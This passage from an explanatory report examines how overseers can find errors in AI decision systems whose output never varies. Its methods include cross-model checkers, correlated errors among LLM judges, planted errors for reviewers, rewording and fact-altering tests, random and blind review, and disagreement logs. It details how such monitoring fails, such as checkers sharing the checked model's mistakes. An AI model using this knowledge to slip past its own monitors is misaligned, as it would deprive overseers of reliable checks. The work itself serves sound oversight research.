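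A low share doesn't prove discrimination either, unless somebody knows how many minority applicants there were, and at the time the application form didn't ask about racial origin. The Commission recommended adding that question. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) had to follow a national cohort of applicants to study whether ethnic minority applicants were at a disadvantage across all 28 British medical schools. That is much more work than changing two answers on a screen, and no individual school had a rule that an investigator could point to.

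It is less clear how much of this was due to consistency, because the program was also explicit, meaning that a person could look up what it did with a surname. A neural network that always returns the same score for the same input is consistent but not explicit. Collier's method would still work on it if he knew which facts to change, but the Commission's other evidence, a readable list of weights, wouldn't exist.

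### Four years without a complaint from outside

In the same case, a consistent system also discriminated for years without being stopped. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and the editorial criticises those who did for failing to report it. The Commission noted that many regarded the machine as unquestionable. Its consistency may have contributed to that, since people tend to grow surer of judgments that repeat, but in 1982 they might have seen it that way simply because it was a computer.

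Looking at the output wouldn't have helped the staff much. A wrongly rejected applicant was one of about 1,500 people rejected each year, and nothing marked the file as unusual. Rejected applicants didn't train at St George's, so the school never learned what kind of doctors they would have become there. No one became suspicious because of a strange score. Evans could see the questions on his screen, some colleagues noticed who was getting places, and Collier had spent years studying discrimination elsewhere.

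The human selectors' discrimination had gone unproved as well, so the program's constant output did not hide something that people had been able to see before. The selectors disagreed with each other enough for Franglen to want to fix it. Their inconsistency probably helped hide their discrimination, because a selector who rejected a good applicant with a foreign name could put it down to an honest difference of opinion. St George's therefore doesn't support the premise that overseers use variation to know where to look, since nobody at the school seems to have used it that way.

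The Commission's recommendations were mostly about people. It said that everyone involved in selection should find out what a program contains, that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage, and that staff should be trained in the risk of discrimination. Each of these makes it more likely that someone will question the process. Applying the same rule to every applicant does not prompt such questions by itself.

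### Biases that no single fact reveals

Collier's test worked because the program used race and sex directly. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that models used in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely receive these as inputs. A standard audit of such a model will correctly find that race had no direct effect, but the model may still put one group at an unjustified disadvantage through other inputs.

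American law treats these as two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means an unjustified harm to a group, whatever the intention. In the case that established disparate impact, the Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees and had little to do with the work. Changing an employee's race on paper would not have changed the outcome. Comparing Black and white employees with the same education would not have revealed the harm either, because the diploma rule caused it.

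Jung and colleagues instead compare people for whom the decision is equally justified. They applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, looking at whether officers frisked the person for weapons. Among people with similar recorded characteristics, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely than white pedestrians to be frisked. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. The first comparison, which is the usual one, adjusted for factors such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

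The decision-makers here were police officers, but the method applies equally to algorithms. However, it requires outcomes, and the police learned whether someone had a weapon only if they searched that person. Jung and colleagues had to estimate the risk for people who weren't searched, then check how much errors in those estimates could change the result. For biases of this kind, the overseer still needs reference answers, which making the output constant doesn't provide.

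Investigators also have to decide what to compare. A form with 40 facts allows 40 single changes and 780 combinations of two, even before choosing what values to try. Investigators know to start with race and sex, but they have no such starting point for an unfamiliar error such as a misread clause. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the task as starting from "an observed gap", such as a difference in hiring rates between men and women, and working out what caused it. Constant output can make finding the cause much less work, but it doesn't help anyone notice the gap.

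## Using a second model as the checker

An insurer whose model always gives the same answer to the same claim can still put that claim to a different model. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if both models are deterministic. Disagreement between models is therefore an obvious candidate to replace the disagreement between runs, which constant output removes. If it works at a reasonable cost, the premise that no affordable signal can replace disagreement between runs is false.

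Some overseers may need a replacement for consistency checks even if nobody removes output variance. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn separately were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A consistency check would then miss more of the mistakes that reasoning didn't fix.

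### What a checker can catch

Suppose a model and its checker are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker is wrong on about 10 of the model's 100 errors. If they share half of their errors, it is wrong on 50.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught because the checker disagrees | 90 | 50 |
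| Errors missed because the checker makes them too | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers flagged because the checker is wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Cases on which the models agree | 820 | 900 |

Correlated errors are errors that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. They make the comparison look better while it catches fewer errors. An insurer in the right-hand column sees more agreement and has fewer flags to investigate, but it misses five times as many errors. Without reference answers, it couldn't tell which column applied to it.

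Comparing two models' answers also flags cases where both are wrong in different ways. If the checker is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the comparison misses 30% of the errors. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so the comparison misses every case where both models are wrong.

### Reading the other model's answer

Tan and colleagues found one pair of models that shared few errors. They took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same mistake in every sample. On only 9.6% of them did Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company, also make the same mistake consistently. The researchers used this difference to build a cross-model probe:

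1. The main model answers a question. A probe trained on its internal activity gives the answer an error score, s₁.
2. The checker reads the question and the answer but writes nothing. A probe trained on the checker's internal activity gives a second score, s₂.
3. The final score is (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂. The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on a separate set of marked answers.

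Adding the checker improved detection of repeated errors for all four main models on both datasets. Average AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were tested on the other dataset.

The checker in these tests was always larger than the main model, so some of the gain may have come from its greater knowledge. A further test compared four checkers on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in science questions. The main model's own probe scored 0.825 on that test.

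| Checker | Family | Checker's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Different | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Different | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The checker's size mattered more than its model family. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter checker to one of about 70 billion added roughly 0.03. Changing the family added about 0.01, which could easily be chance with one main model and one dataset.

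An insurer that rents its main model and can't see inside it could run a large open model over the rented model's answers. The "alone" column shows that this works almost as well as using both probes, though the insurer would still need marked answers for training.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, did without marked answers altogether. They measured how surprised a checker is by each token of the main model's answer:

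cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the checker gives to token t. For a one-token answer, the perplexity is 1 divided by that probability. In one example, Llama-3-8B dates America's entry into the Second World War to 1942 instead of 1941, and the checker, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 2%, the perplexity would be 50.

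On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the main model's own uncertainty. Results varied a lot between pairs of models. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90. When it checked Llama-3-8B on trivia questions with a supporting text, its surprise scored 0.77, below the 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. No model in these tests had more than 8 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana note that asking the checker for its own answer and comparing the two detects errors better, but takes ten to a hundred times as much compute.

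### How alike are models' mistakes?

Studies of many models at once are less encouraging than the 9.6% figure. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

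When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall, even when they came from different companies. According to the researchers' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of these shared errors, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate match on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

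Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which covers every question instead of only the shared errors:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probability each gives to every option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models as accurate as these two would agree, assuming they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The score corrects for chance agreement because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will still agree on at least 81% of questions. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

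The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers didn't establish what explained the rest.

Both measures treat all wrong options as equally tempting, which exaggerates how alike the models are, because unrelated models can also choose the same tempting wrong answer. Some shared "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key, as the audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* suggested. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed the first problem. They ran 38 models five times on each question of ten benchmarks and, for every pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each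 wrong answer was. On average, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than those estimates would predict.

Similar mistakes also distort marking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers without an answer key. It passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

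### Current models as judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With error rates of about 8%, this means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

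The researchers convert such a correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, the result is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, so an insurer that pays for three opinions gets about as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent opinions would provide.

The most discouraging result comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five marked the same work against the same criteria. The decision models give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The Decider is close to the deterministic system this question is about, since it returned identical verdicts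 and probabilities when the researchers repeated a sample of requests minutes later.

From each of seven sets of graded work, the researchers took the 12 errors that a decision model was most confident about. The language models repeated the Decider's wrong verdicts 86.5% of the time and Jev's 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, those rates would have been 47.9% and 50.3%, which are high because the judges tend to give the same few grades. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating the wrong verdicts 79.8% and 94.8% of the time.

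Many of these errors are debatable. In work marked by several people, the markers disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the language models may sometimes have agreed with a reasonable minority. The Decider's makers also trained it partly on labels from an OpenAI model, which may explain some of its resemblance to the other models.

Even so, the approach failed in a practical test. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, in which the decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes doubtful ones to a language model. With the cheaper language models as the fallback, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. A cascade never sends confident errors for checking, and sending them mostly wouldn't have helped.

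Other 2026 results also suggest that different models make the same errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a question from GPQA, a hard science test, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In an exploratory check, two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. Some of that correlation is due to luck, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

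### Why the figures differ

The percentages in these studies measure different things, and a single pair of models can produce all of them. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. They both miss 50 of the same questions, and on 30 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the main model's errors that the checker repeats | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
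| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou, before correction) | 30 ÷ 150 | 20% |
| Correlation between being wrong (Hossain and colleagues) | (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 | 0.44 |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | (0.880 − 0.813) ÷ 0.187 | 0.36 |

An overseer who compares answers needs the first row. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm leaves out every question that the checker gets right, so it doesn't mean a checker misses 60% of errors.

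Tan and colleagues also used open questions, where two models that both lack a fact can invent different wrong answers, whereas a multiple-choice test limits them to a few. The 9.6% excludes questions on which Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer in most samples but not all, and a checker that answers once would usually miss those errors too. Llama3.1-70B also had five times as many parameters as the model it was compared with, so it probably knew many of the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch, by contrast, deliberately picked the most confident errors. Both they and Hossain and colleagues tested much newer models, and if mistakes do become more alike as models become more capable, the 9.6% is probably too low for two of today's leading models.

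| What the overseer checks | Closest evidence | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers in free text | Tan and colleagues: 9.6% of repeated errors shared | A stronger checker catches most repeated errors, though fewer if the models are alike |
| A choice among several categories | Kim and colleagues: 60% match when both are wrong | Multiply by how often the checker is also wrong |
| A choice between two options | Hossain and colleagues: correlation of 0.56 | Leading models miss about 60% of each other's errors |
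| Grades against written criteria | Rao and Callison-Burch: 86.5% to 96.0% repeated | Little help with the most confident errors |

An insurer's model that approves or rejects claims belongs in the third row. The insurer could also ask both models to name the policy clause behind each decision, then compare the clauses. This would give the models more ways to disagree, and might catch some errors that comparing only the decisions would miss.

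### Choosing the checker

The evidence is clearest against letting a model check itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model is right 60% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker still accepts 90% of right answers but accepts 80% of wrong ones, the gain falls to 3 points.

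Checkers from other model families produced larger gains than checkers from the main model's family, and self-checking produced the smallest gains. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the main model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, although it didn't know which model had written them.

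Verifier gain is calculated as if the main model retries until the checker accepts an answer. A deterministic model would return the same rejected answer every time, so its checker could only flag the case for someone else to settle.

Lu and colleagues also found that checkers helped most with mathematics and logic, where testing a solution is often easier than finding one. For factual questions, a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

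A different company's name on the checker is a weak guarantee. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had nearly the same error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open one brought it down to 0.07. That looks like an argument for weak checkers, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Using the study's averages, here is what each kind of checker would do with 1,000 decisions by a leading model that gets 80 wrong:

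| Checker | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
| A small open model (correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches 12 more errors than the leading model but raises 272 more false alarms. The small model flags 348 cases and the leading model flags 65. Staff who inspected the same numbers of cases at random would find about 28 errors and 5 errors, respectively. The leading model is therefore a much more efficient checker, even though it shares more of the checked model's errors. A small checker makes sense only where a missed error is very serious and someone can settle each flag with little effort.

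Other results also mostly favour capable checkers. The largest checkers did best in Tan and colleagues' comparison. Gorbett and Jana found that a checker of the same size from another model family was enough for MMLU, but that a stronger one helped with open questions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in documents and code that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A lightweight model from another company was no better at finding them than Claude in a fresh session. One review by Claude plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. This is weak evidence because the records of the Claude reviews were incomplete and planted errors aren't the mistakes Claude would make by itself.

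Tieman and Markou offer a way to compare candidates without reference answers. They compressed pairs of models' responses to open-ended prompts together, as in a zip file. Responses that follow similar patterns compress better as a pair. After they corrected for the characters each model tends to use, excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the least similar fifth of pairs as among the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing by themselves. The method could help an insurer shortlist candidates, but the relationship is too weak to decide the final choice.

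The best-supported choice of checker is a strong model from a different family than the main model, tested on the overseer's own cases. The test needs reference answers because it has to count how many of the main model's known errors the checker repeats, which overall accuracy doesn't show. If the main model is wrong 10% of the time, a sample of 100 cases will contain only about 10 errors. If the checker's true repeat rate is 50%, an estimate from that sample will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. With 500 cases, it will typically be off by about 7.

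## Checks that work when the output never varies

Overseers can find errors in a system whose output never varies by paying for a second model or by approving some rejected people at random. The other methods are mostly older and simpler, and they find quite different errors.

To compare them, suppose a government agency uses a deterministic language model to decide 10,000 claims a month for a means-tested sickness benefit. Unknown to the agency, the model wrongly refuses 600 of them, for three reasons:

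- **Back payments:** The model counts a one-off payment of back wages as regular income, so it refuses 200 people who qualify.
- **Wording:** On 100 claims the model is almost undecided, and it refuses because of the words the claimant happened to use.
- **Fluctuating illness:** Developers trained the model on officials' past decisions, and the officials were too strict with people whose symptoms come and go. The model refuses 300 such people who qualify.

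The model makes the same 600 mistakes every time the agency reruns the claims.

### Reference sets

The agency can ask experienced officials to work out the right decision on a set of claims without seeing the model's decisions, then compare the two. If the model is deterministic, one run per claim is enough. Running the same claims again next month is useful only for detecting whether somebody has changed the model, because a different answer would reveal the change. Such changes are much harder to detect in a model whose answers vary anyway.

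A reference set finds errors only on the kinds of claim it contains. If the officials took their examples from a training manual that never mentions back payments, the model could score 100% and still get back payments wrong. The answers also go out of date, so an old set would have accepted the superseded Australian rules that models gave in *AusClinBench*. Developers can spoil a set by training on it, so the agency has to keep it secret. If the officials who write the answers are also too strict about fluctuating illnesses, the model's overly strict answers will count as correct.

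### Planting errors for the reviewers

Officials who review the model's decisions may be approving them without reading them. The agency can find out by planting wrong decisions in their queue and counting how many they catch.

Many airports do this with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again with the planted image removed. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 work by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Real bombs almost never appear, and people are worse at spotting rare things, so airports also hope that planted threats keep screeners alert.

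In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 728 screeners' responses to 1.2 million planted threat images at a European airport over four years. Software planted these images in 2.9% of bags. Each screener had to see about 100 of them before the scores could roughly separate better screeners from worse ones. By the last half-year that number had risen to 189, apparently because most screeners caught so many of the images that their scores hardly differed.

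The scores also predicted results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores are therefore a valid but rough guide to how well screeners find real threats.

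Planted threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After adjusting for how they had picked the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software added the item to loose things in a tray and 8% when it added the item to a bag.

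The benefits agency could turn some correct approvals into wrong refusals, write plausible reasons for them, and withdraw the refusals before they reach claimants. If 3% of the decisions in the queue are planted, a reviewer who checks 20 decisions a day needs about eight months to see 100 planted ones. A team of 20 such reviewers would see 100 in less than two weeks, which is enough for a decent estimate of the share the whole team catches.

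That estimate also gives a rough idea of how many real errors get past the reviewers:

real errors in the queue ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and find 60 real ones, the queue probably held about 150 real errors, and about 90 of them got through. This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If reviewers catch only 20% of the real ones, the queue held 300. An agency that plants obvious errors will underestimate how many real ones it is missing.

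Planting errors tests only the reviewers. Even if they missed every planted error, the agency wouldn't learn that the model mishandles back payments.

### Rewording a claim

Overseers who don't know the right answers can still test the model by changing a claim in a way that shouldn't affect the decision. The simplest change is to reword the claim.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tried this on 13 models that are now well over a year old. They had a language model reword each question several ways, then discarded versions that were too close to the original or failed either of two automated tests for a change in meaning. Human checkers agreed that the meaning was unchanged in 92% to 98% of a sample, depending on the benchmark.

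Each model then answered every version under deterministic settings. Overall accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. In the worst cases, almost half the questions got different marks (right, wrong or not answered) under different wordings.

However, many errors persisted when the questions were reworded. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in their original wording. It got the same mark for every wording on 70.3% of the questions. It could have been right every time on at most 38.3%, so it was wrong every time or gave no answer every time on at least 32%, which is over half of the questions it originally failed. Someone comparing the answers instead of the marks would notice some of these errors, because different wrong answers get the same mark, but would not notice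 those where the wrong answer stayed the same.

Rewording may also reveal less as models improve. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and found that larger models were more accurate and more stable, as were models that reasoned before answering.

Checking whether an answer changes when the options are presented differently can also raise false alarms. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), the decision model Jev answered 731 ten-option questions, with the options presented in eight different ways. Its accuracy varied by about two percentage points between presentations, but 28% to 29.5% of the answers it first got right became wrong under at least one other presentation. On hard questions, at least half did. A changed answer is good evidence that the model finds a question difficult, but weaker evidence that its original answer was wrong.

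*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write rewordings that keep the meaning but make other models fail. A tool like this could help the agency find more claims on which the model is unstable. But it would miss the back-payment error, because it looks for right answers that become wrong after rewording. Every accurate rewording of the claim still mentions the back payment, so a model that wrongly counts the payment as income refuses every version.

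Whole patterns of behaviour can also persist when prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often four models prioritised protecting a particular subject when they had to choose what to deal with first. The researchers found no statistically reliable change across 262 reworded prompts, but they caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

### Altering a fact

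Changing a fact can expose errors that rewording can't. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out a general rule for cases where nobody knows the right answer:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) is true, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must be true

Here the x's are related inputs, the y's are their correct answers, and P and Q are conditions a person can verify. If the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

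For the agency, P could be "the second claim is the first claim plus a one-off back payment", and Q could be "both claims get the same decision". Adding a $2,000 back payment to an approved claim might turn it into a refusal, which would expose the error. The agency can run this check without knowing whether the claimant qualifies, as long as it knows that a back payment shouldn't affect the decision.

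Somebody has to think of the test, though. The agency's regulations list which facts should count, so officials could write a test for each clause, which is more manageable than trying every possible change to a file. But the regulations may not specify how much weight to give an illness that comes and goes, and then no such test would catch the 300 wrong refusals.

### Comparing decisions with a different measure

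When the model refuses people with fluctuating illnesses, it repeats what officials used to do, so checking it against the officials' past decisions won't reveal the error. The agency needs a measure that the officials didn't produce.

The best-known example of this kind of check tested a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019, in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested it using records for 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. For those above the 55th, doctors got extra information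 and decided whether the patient would benefit.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and it looked sound by that measure. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The researchers then compared the same scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Both results can be true because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill white patients, partly due to having less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

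Several other checks would have missed the problem. The algorithm didn't use race, so changing a patient's race on the form, as Collier did with the St George's program, would have had no effect. A reference set made of actual costs would have confirmed that the algorithm was accurate. Doctors could use their own judgment, but the patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, barely more than the 18.3% that the researchers got by choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

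According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients. A new version that predicted a combination of cost and illness reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports an 84% reduction.

This check worked partly because the hospital recorded illnesses whether or not a patient was in the programme. A lender has no such record of how rejected applicants would have repaid. The rival measure can also be biased. People who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses, so counting diagnoses may understate how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood pressure and blood tests, and by those measures too, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

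Comparing a system's outputs with outcomes can also show that it performs poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. A comparison with outcomes from 38,455 hospitalizations showed that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out these error rates.

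The benefits agency could compare its decisions with later hospital stays. If refused claimants with fluctuating illnesses spend far more days in hospital than other refused claimants, the model is probably too strict with them. The comparison is unlikely to expose the back-payment error, because that error concerns income, not health. Successful appeals might reveal both errors, but only among people who appeal.

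### Random review

To find errors that nobody has thought of testing for, officials have to read ordinary claims picked at random. If a share f of all claims contains a certain error, the chance that a random sample of n claims includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The back-payment error affects 2% of claims, so a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing one. The same sample has a 78% chance of containing the wording error, which affects 1%. For an error that affects one claim in 1,000, the agency would need a sample of about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance.

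But a reviewer can read a wrong decision without recognising it. If reviewers recognise a share d of the errors they read, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rejected only 17% of the AI's wrong answers when the explanations were consistent. If the agency's reviewers did no better, the chance of finding the back-payment error in 150 claims would drop from 95% to 40%, and they would need to check about 880 claims to restore it to 95%. Benefits officials should do better than people answering hard factual questions from outside their field. But a refusal that cites "income above the limit" and adds up the figures correctly will still look fine to anyone who doesn't check where the money came from.

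### Deciding before seeing the answer

The agency can have reviewers decide each claim before they see the model's decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment on identifying aircraft. Participants first classified an aircraft, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The agency would get an independent decision to compare with the model's and see how often reviewers drop their own decision once they know the model's.

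The evidence for hiding the AI's answer from reviewers is mostly indirect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with 290 people, comparing an AI that recommends an answer with one designed around weighing hypotheses. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Overall performance was the same with both designs, but the recommendations changed which mistakes people made. That matters to an agency looking for a particular error, but it doesn't show that blind reviewers would make fewer mistakes.

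*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the other studies with those conditions found much weaker evidence of bias. Trained officials with an interest in getting claims right may therefore be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest.

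The effort required to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If an official can approve a decision with one click but has to write a page to overturn it, fewer errors will be discovered. Blind review partly avoids this problem because the reviewer has to do the work whether or not they end up agreeing with the AI.

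A blind review needn't take much longer. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), one reviewer took a median of 2.3 minutes to check an AI-generated advertisement with the AI judges' findings hidden, and 3.0 minutes with them visible. But the reviewer had already seen the advertisements before the blind round, which probably made it faster. Benefit claims take longer to check than advertisements. At half an hour each, 150 blind reviews would take one official about two working weeks.

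Officials also make mistakes. Suppose they are too strict about fluctuating illnesses, as before, and also get 10% of claims wrong for unrelated reasons. In a random sample of 150 claims, they would disagree with the model about 18 times, but the model would be wrong in only about four of those cases. A third person has to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which decision came from the model. The model would also have wrongly refused four or five people in the sample with fluctuating illnesses, and the officials would mostly have agreed with those refusals.

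When a disagreement is the model's error, deterministic output makes it easier to find the cause and the other claims affected. Officials can remove the back payment from that claim, see the refusal change to an approval, and then search the other claims for back payments. If they instead treat the refusal as a one-off error and correct only that claim, the other 199 people will still be refused.

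### Keeping the disagreement in a log

The agency wants constant output because identical claimants should get identical decisions. But only the decision that it sends to the claimant has to be constant. The model can still produce other answers that the claimant never sees:

1. The model decides the claim at temperature zero, and the agency issues that decision.
2. A separate program has the model decide the same claim ten more times at a higher temperature.
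3. The program records how many of the ten decisions differ from the issued one.
4. Officials review the claims with the most disagreement.

The extra answers don't affect the issued decision, so it stays as consistent as before. The overseer also keeps the signal that constant output would hide. For one of the 100 wording-sensitive claims, for example, the log might show six refusals and four approvals.

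A log is much less useful if training has made the output constant, because a model that has learned to give a wrong answer 99.9% of the time will almost always give that same answer in all ten of ten samples. Recording the probabilities as well might help a little. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen et al., 2023) found that even highly consistent models usually gave significant weight to alternative answers. But the study tested models from 2023 on questions with more than one correct answer, so those alternatives weren't signs of error.

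The review in step 4 could bring back some unequal treatment. Two identical claims might get different random samples, which could lead an official to review only one of them. The agency can mostly prevent this by using the same ten seeds for every claim, because identical claims then produce identical logs, apart from numerical differences.

How much a log would catch depends heavily on the model. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents answered 226 questions about changes in land seen in satellite images, three times each. The counts also make it possible to work out what share of a model's wrong answers fell on questions that it got right at least once, and which a log of the three answers would therefore flag:

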